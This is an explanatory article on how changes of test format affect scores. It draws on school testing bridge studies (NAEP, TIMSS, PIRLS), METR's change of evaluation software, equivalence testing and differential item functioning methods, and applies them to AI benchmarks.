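| Model | Lettered format | Cloze format | Change without letters |
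|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 57.4% | +16.0 points |
| InstructGPT | 77.4% | 58.4% | −19.0 points |
| Codex | 83.0% | 65.6% | −17.4 points |

Removing the letters helped the model that did badly on the check, as the interaction hypothesis predicts. The interaction is about 34 points, and no change of scale could reverse it. But more than half of it comes from InstructGPT and Codex scoring lower without the letters. The cloze format removes the need to handle letters, but it also prevents the model from comparing the options. It can also favour an answer just because the wording is common. It is therefore a poor accommodation for a model that can already handle letters. The evidence is also limited, because only one model did badly on the check and the other two are further-trained versions of it. The check used questions from the same science test, although the three models showed the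 same pattern on two other tests.

A later study, *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the type of question can matter more than the model. It compared the same two formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% without. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% without. Nearly all the models did better in the same format on a given benchmark. An evaluator who tried only HellaSwag might wrongly conclude that models can't handle letters. Running the two-by-two design on several kinds of question would guard against this mistake.

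In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested more models but had no separate check. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, a harder and an easier format for each skill. For two kinds of reasoning, the model had to produce an answer in the harder format, while in the easier one they compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. For grammar, in the harder format they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and in the easier one they compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. For predicting the last word of a passage, the harder format added an explicit question.

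Smaller models lost more from the harder format, and the interaction between model size and format was statistically significant for three of the four skills. The exception was a set of reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank conclude that the demands of a test can hide smaller models' abilities. However, model size is a poor substitute for checking which skill a model lacks, because smaller models are usually worse at both the target skill and following instructions. The study does not show which missing skill caused their larger losses.

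The two formats may also measure slightly different things. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that asking a model about a sentence and measuring the sentence's probability may test different sides of the model's ability, much as understanding and producing speech are different sides of a person's. If so, the smaller models could have gained partly because the skill being tested changed.

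Other studies leave out one of the four averages. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a stronger model's image descriptions raised a weak model's score on a visual reasoning test from 22.0% to 82.5%. The stronger model scored 93.0% without descriptions, but the paper does not report its score with them on that test, so the interaction is unknown. Even that score would have been hard to interpret, because the stronger model could gain at most 7 points and the weak one was bound to gain more.

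## Giving the same models both formats

An evaluator may know that a format change removed an obstacle without knowing how much it changed each score. A bridge study measures this by giving the same models both the old and new formats under otherwise identical conditions. Without one, an evaluator who compares last year's results in the old format with this year's in the new one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the test and how much from the models.

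Schools run bridge studies either by giving each format to a different group, chosen at random from the same population, or by giving both formats to the same students.

### Randomly equivalent groups

If testers assign the formats to students at random, the two groups should be equally able on average, apart from a sampling error that the testers can calculate. Any further difference between the groups' average scores comes from the format.

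NAEP used this design in 2024, when it introduced Chromebooks alongside its Microsoft Surface Pro tablets. Donoghue and Xu, in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*, report the results for grade 12, the last year of American high school. The questions, time limits and procedures were identical, but the Chromebooks had slightly smaller screens of a different shape and no stylus. Within each school, NAEP assigned Surface Pros and Chromebooks in a ratio of 13 to 12 where practical. It assigned slightly more Surface Pros so that it could continue its trend with those students alone if scores from the two devices were not comparable.

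In mathematics, students earned an average of 37.8% of the marks on the Surface Pro and 37.7% on the Chromebook. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference, was 0.29 points, so a gap of 0.1 is well within what sampling would produce if the device had no effect. The reading averages were 55.2% and 54.9%. Donoghue and Xu found no significant differences between the devices when they divided students by gender, race, disability, family income or whether they were still learning English. NAEP therefore reported the two samples together.

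When NAEP moved the same grade 12 tests from paper to tablets five years earlier, it also assigned students to a format at random. Students scored 2.6 points lower on tablets in mathematics, with a standard error of 0.29, and 1.9 points lower in reading. The 2024 study was just as precise in mathematics, so it would very probably have detected a loss of that size.

NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, switched younger students to screens in 2017. It explained in a letter to Louisiana (NCES, 2018) that it had assumed from the start that the format would affect scores and that the two versions would not be comparable without linking. An evaluator who makes the same assumption will collect old-format results while that is still possible.

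It is better to run every model on every task in both formats. Giving each format to a different random group of models would not work, because there are too few models. If 14 models have scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, two random groups of seven would typically differ by about 8 points through chance alone (15 × √(2/7)), which would hide most format effects. An evaluator who can't run every task twice could instead split the tasks at random and give each half in one format, but one half may happen to be harder.

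### The same test takers in both formats

TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools, tried the second design before it moved to computers. In 2017 its organisers gave students in 25 countries both a paper test and a computer version called eTIMSS. Each country aimed to test 800 students per grade. Half took the paper test first and half the computer test.

The balanced order matters because students get tired and learn from practice. If everyone had started on paper, the computer scores would have reflected both the new format and the effect of having just taken a similar test. The organisers also made sure no student saw the same question twice, and they rotated the sets of questions so that each set appeared in both formats across the sample.

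The organisers left out of the main comparison some questions that clearly did not work on screen. On the rest, students scored 3.6 percentage points lower on the computer in fourth-grade mathematics and 3.4 points lower in eighth-grade mathematics. The losses in science were 1.7 and 1.5 points. On the TIMSS reporting scale, the loss in mathematics was 14 points, about a quarter of what primary school students gain in a year.

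The correlation between paper and computer scores was above 0.95, and countries kept almost the same order. The organisers took this as evidence that eTIMSS measured the same skills but was harder. However, the correlation doesn't measure the difference in difficulty, because it would have been 1 even if every student had scored exactly 14 points lower on the computer version.

The early study also gave the organisers time to fix faults. The on-screen number pad made fractions awkward to enter, and up to half the students gave no answer on a few questions that needed a lot of scrolling. Foy, Fishbein and colleagues explain in *Implementing the TIMSS 2019 Scaling Methodology* that the results also led TIMSS to include a second bridge in the 2019 test itself. Countries that had taken part in 2015 and were moving to computers gave the old paper questions to an extra 1,500 students per grade,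 drawn at random from the same population.

The second design suits AI models better than students, because a model can attempt the same task in both formats without remembering it, as long as the scaffold keeps no notes or files between runs. The evaluator can then compare the results task by task. The order can still matter, because a developer or hosting company may change its service without notice. If an evaluator finishes all the old-format runs in March and starts the new ones in April, a change between them will look like an effect of the format. Running both formats in random order over the same days avoids this.

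### How moving to screens affected scores

The second TIMSS bridge confirmed the loss, according to von Davier, Foy and colleagues, in *Examining eTIMSS Country Differences Between eTIMSS Data and Bridge Data*. PIRLS, a reading study run by the same centre, found a larger one when it moved to computers in 2021, as Yin, Fishbein and colleagues, in *Examining Country-Level Differences Between digitalPIRLS Data and Bridge Data*, report. These are the average percentages correct from the three transitions:

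| Test | Paper | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP 2019, grade 12 mathematics | 43.7 | 41.1 | −2.6 |
| NAEP 2019, grade 12 reading | 59.1 | 57.2 | −1.9 |
| TIMSS 2019, grade 4 mathematics | 53.4 | 50.8 | −2.6 |
| TIMSS 2019, grade 4 science | 51.5 | 49.7 | −1.8 |
| TIMSS 2019, grade 8 mathematics | 47.4 | 43.7 | −3.7 |
| TIMSS 2019, grade 8 science | 47.8 | 45.7 | −2.1 |
| PIRLS 2021, grade 4 reading | 66.8 | 60.6 | −6.2 |

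The TIMSS figures cover only questions that behaved alike in both formats, so they may understate the effect on the whole test.

*Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12* reports the same pattern in a much larger set of NAEP results, covering about 930,000 students and 1,385 questions in six subjects. Scores were generally lower on screen, with greater losses for younger students and the largest in fourth-grade reading. After the researchers allowed for this overall effect, differences between groups of students were small and mostly not significant. Students' reports of how hard the test was, or how hard they had tried, did not consistently match the change in their scores, so asking test takers about a format cannot replace measuring its effect.

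The causes are less clear than the size of the effect. *Making sense of mode effects* (Sweiry, 2025), a report for England's exam regulator, traces them to four stages of answering a question: taking in the information, thinking, giving the answer and revising it. For example, students can write on a paper diagram while they think, and students at a computer may have to answer with an unfamiliar drawing tool.

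An average can also hide large differences between test takers. In fourth-grade mathematics, the average loss on the computer was 2.65 points, but Georgia scored 8.3 points lower and the Czech Republic scored about a point higher. Georgia's extra loss of about 5.6 points corresponds to the model-by-format effect in an AI evaluation. Von Davier and colleagues warn that some such results will arise by chance when there are many countries. With 28 countries and the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two to cross the threshold by chance. Four did, so some of the differences are probably real, but we can't tell which from these figures.

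A similar worry led to a dispute over the 2017 NAEP results. About 80% of students took that test on digital devices, and Education Week reported that Louisiana's schools chief, among others, feared this put states whose students had little experience with computer tests at a disadvantage. An outside analysis found larger average declines in states that had not used online testing before. Those states may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove the format was responsible. AI evaluators face the same problem when some developers have trained their models to work with the new scaffold and others have not.

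Format effects can also fade. The Fordham Institute's *How does phasing out paper-and-pencil tests affect student performance?* describes research by Backes and Cowen on a move to online tests. In the first year, the move lowered scores by the equivalent of 5.4 months of learning in mathematics and 11 months in English. For students taking the online test a second time, the effect was about a third as large in mathematics and half as large in English, apparently because they had become familiar with the format. A model does not gain familiarity by taking a test, but its successors may gain it if their developers train them on the new format. A comparison between formats based on today's models may therefore not apply to next year's.

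### METR's change of software and tasks

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes two changes made to this measurement at once in January 2026. METR replaced Vivaria, evaluation software that it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It also expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

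To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks with both. These are the estimated horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
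| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not reported | 320 |

METR then ran a paired test for each model on the old tasks. It took the difference between the model's success rates with Vivaria and Inspect on each task, and checked whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold slightly improved their performance.

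METR needed the paired test because the uncertainty around each horizon is very wide. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes with Vivaria and from 106 to 1,258 with Inspect. The two intervals would have overlapped even if Inspect had doubled the horizon. The intervals are wide partly because a different selection of tasks could have given a very different result. But both programs ran the same tasks, so comparing them task by task removes most of this uncertainty.

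Some of the horizons changed by a third, which sounds like a lot for a change of software. Part of the reason is the way the measure works. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula for a model's chance of success, which can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 56% on tasks of a given length makes the horizon about 50% longer. The effect may be stronger for weaker models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. GPT-4o's horizon is in this range, so a small change in its success rate could explain the fall from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

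The table also shows that the software's effect depended on the tasks. Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon with either program, by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect. An early version of GPT-4 gives cleaner evidence about the tasks, because METR kept using Vivaria when it ran the model on the new ones. The model's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, which the new software could not have caused.

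METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons also changed, falling from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. The trend line became steeper because horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

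Judging by the bridge, the software may have played some part. On the old tasks, the horizon doubled about 5.0 times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 with Vivaria, and about 5.5 times with Inspect. At that rate, the new software alone would shorten the doubling time by about 9%, compared with the 21% METR reported for both changes together. But two models are too few to establish this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% each time. The choice of tasks may therefore affect the trend more than uncertainty about how long they take people.

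METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some models were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold before they could use tools. METR also left out models that were far behind the best when they were released, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. As a result, no model from before 2023 has a new estimate. METR's long-run trend combines old estimates for those models with new ones for the rest, and its doubling time is still 196 days. This is weak evidence that the long-run trend is unaffected, because both versions use the same estimates for the earliest models.

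In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The January figures above predate it. Scores are easiest to keep comparable when only the analysis changes, because an evaluator who has kept the results of every run can recalculate all the old scores without rerunning any models.

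### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

A significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A small or noisy study can rarely rule out zero, so it is more likely than a good study to find "no significant difference".

Sweiry describes an experiment in which 219 fourth-graders took a reading test in one of three formats. Those who read on paper answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, and those who scrolled through the text on a screen answered 52.2%. The 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the 6.2-point difference found in PIRLS, which tested enough students to rule out chance.

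The same problem affects small groups in NAEP's 2024 device study. American Indian and Alaska Native students scored 5.6 points higher in mathematics on the Surface Pro, with a standard error of 5.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 17 points, so the data are compatible with either no device effect or a large one for these students.

METR used paired tests to check for differences but did not define how small a difference would have to be not to matter. The tests therefore do not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 perform equally well with Vivaria and Inspect.

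To show equivalence, an evaluator first decides on a margin, which is the largest difference that would make no practical difference to the use of the score. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin and also a gain as large as the margin. Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure. At the 5% level, it comes down to calculating a 90% confidence interval:

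average difference ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole interval is inside the margin, the formats are equivalent for that purpose. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error in one direction.

Here are four possible results for a model, using a margin of 3 percentage points:

| Average difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
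|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −2.0 to 1.0 | No | Equivalent |
| −1.0 | 1.4 | −3.3 to 1.3 | No | Undecided: the study needs more data |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes | Equivalent: the difference is real but too small to matter |
| −6.0 | 1.4 | −8.3 to −3.7 | Yes | Not equivalent |

A significance test alone would lead to the wrong conclusion for the second and third rows. NAEP's overall mathematics result for the two devices would pass even with a margin of 1 point, because its interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6.

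The margin depends on the decision the score supports. If two leading models are 2 points apart, a margin of 3 points is too wide for comparing one model's score on the old format with the other's score on the new one. The same margin may be small enough for tracking progress over several years in which scores have risen by 40 points. For a measure like METR's, the evaluator should state the margin as both a success rate and a time horizon, since a small change in one can be a large change in the other.

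The margin also determines how many tasks the study needs. If the formats are truly equal, the number of tasks that gives an 80% chance of showing it is about:

*n* = 8.6 × *s*² / *margin*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between a model's success rates in the two formats, taken task by task. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many tasks.

Repeating the runs on each task makes *s* smaller. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, and the format has no effect. With one run per task in each format, *s* is about 41 points, and a margin of 3 points requires almost 1,600 tasks.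 With eight runs, *s* is about 14 points, and 200 tasks are enough. The total number of runs is about the same, but few benchmarks have 1,600 tasks. If the new format makes some tasks easier and others harder, repeated runs won't remove that variation from *s*, and the evaluator will need more tasks to reach the same margin.

### Steps for an AI bridge study

1. **Freeze everything except the format.** Keep the same model version, settings, hosting company, tasks, grading, tools and limits on time and text. If two things have to change, run all four combinations on at least a few models, as METR did with its software and tasks.

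2. **Fix faults on separate tasks.** METR chooses a scaffold and corrects spurious failures on a small development set before it starts the main test. An evaluator who adjusts the new format on the bridge tasks until the scores match has not shown that they would match on other tasks.

3. **Set the margin before seeing any results.** Write down the largest difference that could be ignored, both for each model and for the average of all models.

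4. **Choose models and tasks whose scores have room to move.** Include weak and strong models from several developers. A later conversion between formats will need enough of these models to serve as anchors. Tasks that a model always solves can't show whether a format helps it. METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report for February.

5. **Run both formats over the same days.** Use fresh sessions, mix the formats in random order, and repeat every task several times. METR's current practice is six runs per task.

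6. **Pair the results by task.** For each model, subtract the success rate in the old format from the rate in the new one on every task, then average the differences. Similar tasks tend to shift together, so treat them as a group when calculating the standard error. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families, and it resamples whole families when it estimates uncertainty.

7. **Test each model for equivalence, then compare the models.** On METR's old tasks, Inspect lowered the five horizons by an average of only about 6%, although it shortened GPT-4o's by 35% and lengthened Sonnet 4.5's by 34%. To claim that a format leaves every model unaffected, every model has to pass the equivalence test. When looking for models that react unusually, allow for the number of tests, because with 20 unaffected models the usual 5% threshold will produce one false alarm on average.

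If every model scores about the same in both formats, the evaluator can treat old and new scores as interchangeable. If all the models' scores shift by about the same amount, converting the old scores may make them usable. If the scores shift by different amounts, no single correction will be right for every model, and the evaluator should compare models only within the same format.

Evaluators should test the models closest to withdrawal first, since they can test newer models later. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks with Vivaria just before the two models became unavailable. Both models therefore have scores on the new tasks, but METR can no longer find out how they would have scored with Inspect. An evaluator who learns that a model will soon be withdrawn should run it in both formats immediately, even if the new format is not quite finished, and save the full records.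 If the final format differs from the draft, the evaluator can run a newer model in both versions to see whether the difference matters.

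## Checking whether individual questions behave the same way

A model can get the same average score in two formats even though many of the questions have become easier or harder. Suppose a science benchmark has 50 questions with tables and 50 with diagrams, and a new version replaces every picture with text. A model gets these results:

| Questions | Right with pictures | Right with text |
|---|---|---|
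| 50 with tables | 35 | 45 |
| 50 with diagrams | 35 | 25 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 |

The text made the tables easier to use and the diagrams harder, and the two effects cancelled out. They would not cancel out with a different mix of questions. If 80 questions had tables and 20 had diagrams, the model would score 70% with pictures and 82% with text.

Models with nearly equal totals can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports that two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven right answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. But one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. An evaluator who wants to know whether two formats measure the same thing therefore has to compare them question by question.

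### Differential item functioning and measurement invariance

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder in one group or format than in another for test takers of equal ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is a difference in how well the groups perform. If strong models take one format and weak models take the other, every question will look harder in the weak models' format even without DIF, so the comparison has to be between models of equal ability.

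Measurement invariance applies the same idea to the whole test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition, which can be written as:

*F*(*X* | *θ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *θ*)

*X* stands for the answers, *θ* for ability, *g* for the group or format, and *F* for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know a test taker's ability, knowing the format doesn't further help us predict their answers.

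Researchers usually test this in stages, using a simple model of the score on each question:

score = *α* + *λθ* + noise

The loading *λ* is how much the score rises with ability. The intercept *α* is the expected score at a fixed baseline ability, so it reflects how easy the question is. Each level of invariance requires more of the test to stay the same, and permits more comparisons:

| Level | What is the same in both formats | What an evaluator can compare |
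|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of abilities, and which questions measure each one | The structure of the test, but not its scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How ability relates to something else, such as model size |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average scores across formats |

Researchers test a level by fitting two statistical models, one that lets the loadings or intercepts differ between groups and one that forces them to be equal. They can then compare the models using the comparative fit index, which measures how well a model fits the data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes a common rule that the loadings or intercepts probably differ if forcing them to be equal changes the index by more than 0.01.

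If a level of invariance fails, researchers look for the questions responsible, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* explains. A question whose intercept differs between formats has differential item functioning (DIF), so a DIF analysis can identify the questions that violate scalar invariance.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, describe a way to detect DIF that needs only counts of right and wrong answers. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation, adopted it for its own tests. For each question, the tester follows these steps:

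1. Sort the test takers into bands with similar total scores, as an estimate of their ability.
2. Within each band, count the right and wrong answers in each format.
3. Calculate each band's odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer in format A divided by the odds in format B.
4. Combine the bands into a common odds ratio.
5. Convert the result to a standard scale, and check both its size and its uncertainty.

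Suppose 160 test takers fall into two ability bands, and half of each band takes the question in each format:

| Ability band | Format A | Format B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 right, 10 wrong | 20 right, 20 wrong | (30 × 20) / (10 × 20) = 3 |
| Higher | 36 right, 4 wrong | 30 right, 10 wrong | (36 × 10) / (4 × 30) = 3 |

To combine the bands, the tester divides each product by the number of test takers in its band, which is 80 here, and adds up the results:

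common odds ratio = (600/80 + 360/80) / (200/80 + 120/80) = 12 / 4 = 3

The odds of a right answer are three times as high in format A in both bands. The accuracy gap is 25 percentage points in the lower band and 15 in the higher one, because the stronger test takers are closer to 100%.

ETS puts the odds ratio on its delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(3) ≈ −2.6

The minus sign means that the question is harder in format B. In logits, the units of log-odds, the difference is ln(3), or about 1.1. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives the ETS categories in these units. An effect is slight to moderate if it is at least 0.43 logits and differs significantly from zero. It is moderate to large if it is at least 0.64 logits and significantly larger than 0.43.

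At 1.1 logits, the effect is easily large enough for the top category, but it only just meets the statistical condition. Its standard error is about 0.39, so a one-sided 5% test requires an effect of at least 0.43 + 1.645 × 0.39, or about 1.07. The question would fail a rougher rule that uses two standard errors, which requires about 1.2. Even 160 test takers are barely enough to confirm a large effect on a single question.

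### The same check with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question together. To look for DIF between formats, an evaluator can give each question an extra difficulty in the new format:

log-odds of a right answer = *θ* − *b* − *F* × (*μ* + *δ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty in the old format, and *F* is 0 in the old format and 1 in the new one. *μ* is the average change in difficulty across all questions, and *δ* is the further change for this question, or its DIF. A bridge study that compares only average scores can detect *μ* but misses values of *δ* that cancel out across questions.

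If *μ* is zero, the question in the Mantel-Haenszel example has a *δ* of about 1.1 logits. A model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly in format A would have a 25% chance in format B.

This equation extends the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning* (Zwick, 1989) recounts Holland and Thayer's finding that a question without DIF under the Rasch model also shows none under the Mantel-Haenszel method, given suitable matching. More complex forms of IRT add a discrimination parameter, which is how sharply a question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and a guessing parameter, which is the chance that a very weak test taker answers correctly. Discrimination corresponds to a loading, so a format can change it without changing the question's average difficulty.

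### What schools found

Differential item functioning (DIF) can be common when tests change. The National Research Council's *Effects of Accommodations on Test Performance* (2002) describes an analysis of NAEP's 1996 science tests. When researchers compared students who had accommodations with students who took the standard test, they found DIF in 37% of the fourth-grade questions and 28% of the twelfth-grade ones. In comparisons of Black and white students, the figures were only 10% and 12%, respectively.

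These figures do not show that the accommodations caused the DIF, because the students who received them had disabilities or were still learning English, and either could make particular questions harder. NAEP also compared whole samples of students tested with and without accommodations available, and found that a single IRT model fit both about equally well. But most students in both samples would not have used an accommodation, so this result is weak evidence about those who did.

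To measure how much variation to expect from chance, the NAEP researchers also split one sample into random halves and compared them as they had compared the real groups. Similarly, an AI evaluator can run the old format twice and count how many questions appear to have DIF between the two sets of runs. If comparing the old format with the new one flags no more questions than that, the flags may be noise.

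Vidal Rodeiro and Lim (2025), in *Assessment mode effects and their relationship with item characteristics*, compared paper exams with digital practice exams from Cambridge University Press & Assessment. They found differential item functioning (DIF) in about one in six of 237 questions. More of these questions were harder on paper than were harder on screen, but no subject was consistently harder in one format. Questions that required students to find information in a text were about twice as likely to show DIF as those that used texts in other ways. Questions that asked students to show their working seemed harder on screen.

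Vidal Rodeiro and Lim classified every question before looking for differential item functioning (DIF), so they could not fit the categories to the results. But different groups of students took the two versions, and some types of question had little data. The types that stood out therefore need to be tested again before they can be treated as causes of DIF.

Translation affects more questions. Ercikan and Por, in *Comparability in Multilingual and Multicultural Assessment Contexts*, report that studies of English and French tests in Canada found DIF in 18% to 60% of questions. A comparison of TIMSS science questions in the United States and France found it in 79%. Some studies still found little difference in total scores, because questions that favoured one language offset those that favoured the other. Scores on a single topic or on a different selection of questions could still differ.

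### Translated AI benchmarks

When a benchmark is used to support claims about mathematical ability, translating it is a change of format, because understanding the language is then an access skill. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions keep their properties when translated. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

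Dhar and colleagues fitted IRT separately in each language, which gives every language its own ability scale. To line up each scale with the English one, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking had varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages:

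| Benchmark | Tested questions with DIF | Range across languages | Average change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

For a model with about an even chance of answering a question correctly, the average change across both benchmarks shifts that chance by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of differential item functioning (DIF) on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

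The percentages exclude the anchor questions, which Dhar and colleagues had chosen for their stability. On MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested questions had DIF, which is about 90 questions, or 36% of the full 250 if none of the anchors had DIF. The average changes are also somewhat too high because they ignore whether a question became easier or harder, so random errors in either direction increase them. But noise is unlikely to account for most of a change of more than one logit.

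Discrimination, or how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, changed even more between languages than difficulty did. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between the languages' rankings of the MGSM questions was 0.54 for difficulty but only about 0.19 for discrimination. To check whether poor estimates of discrimination caused the disagreement, Dhar and colleagues split the models in half within each language and compared the two halves' estimates. These had an average correlation of 0.61, against about 0.10 between languages, so noise does not explain most of the disagreement.

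Similar difficulty rankings across languages are not evidence that individual questions are free of DIF. Dhar and colleagues describe science and technical subjects as the most stable because their difficulty rankings were most similar across languages. Their DIF results for Global MMLU don't fully support this. They found DIF in 45% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest rate of the six subject areas, and in 24% of humanities questions. Both results can be true, because questions that differ widely in difficulty can keep roughly the same order even when many of them shift.

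### Problems with AI data

The small number of models is a particular problem for DIF analysis, which examines one question at a time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from 12 models on most of its benchmarks. Twelve models may be enough to describe how difficulty varies across a benchmark, but they are too few to find DIF in single questions. If 12 models take a question in one format and 12 others take it in another, an effect has to reach about 1.6 logits, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 17% correct, to be statistically significant.

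In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Faster estimation methods could give unreliable results for questions and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses the safeguard that Jiang and colleagues recommend, which is to generate artificial results from the fitted IRT model, refit the model to them, and check whether it recovers the question difficulties that produced them.

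A long list of models may contain few independent ones. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few original models. If 40 models derive from the same parent, a question that appeared in the parent's training data may look easier for all 40. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out one model family at a time and seeing whether the same questions still show DIF.

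Matching models by their total scores is misleading if the new format has distorted those scores. If the format makes half the questions one logit harder and leaves the rest unchanged, the average question becomes half a logit harder. Compared with that average, the affected questions look half a logit harder and the unaffected ones half a logit easier. Both differences exceed the ETS threshold of 0.43 logits, and the matched results don't show which half changed.

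Testers usually deal with this by purification. They remove the questions with DIF from the matching score, recalculate it and test every question again. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers this method for school tests. Purification works well only if most questions are unaffected. If the new format changes a minority of questions, an evaluator can instead match on questions that are identical in both formats, such as those that never had a picture.

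A bridge study does not require matching test takers, because the same model takes both formats. In the example, half the questions would show a fall of one logit and the rest would show none. The standard error in the Mantel-Haenszel example assumes separate groups of test takers, so a bridge study needs a paired calculation.

Testing hundreds of questions also multiplies the false alarms, to about 25 among 500 unaffected questions at the usual 5% threshold. Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions below a chosen limit. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

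*p* ≤ (rank / number of questions) × limit

The evaluator then flags that question and all those ranked before it. With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, the 20th smallest *p*-value would have to be 0.002 or less. Also requiring a minimum effect size, as ETS does, avoids flagging differences too small to matter.

### What to do with a flagged question

Briggs points out in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for a question to be biased. Suppose larger print makes 10 questions easier because some models could not read them before. Those questions will show DIF, but the new versions are better, so deleting them would undo the improvement. But if a question became easier because its new wording gives away the answer, the evaluator should rewrite it.

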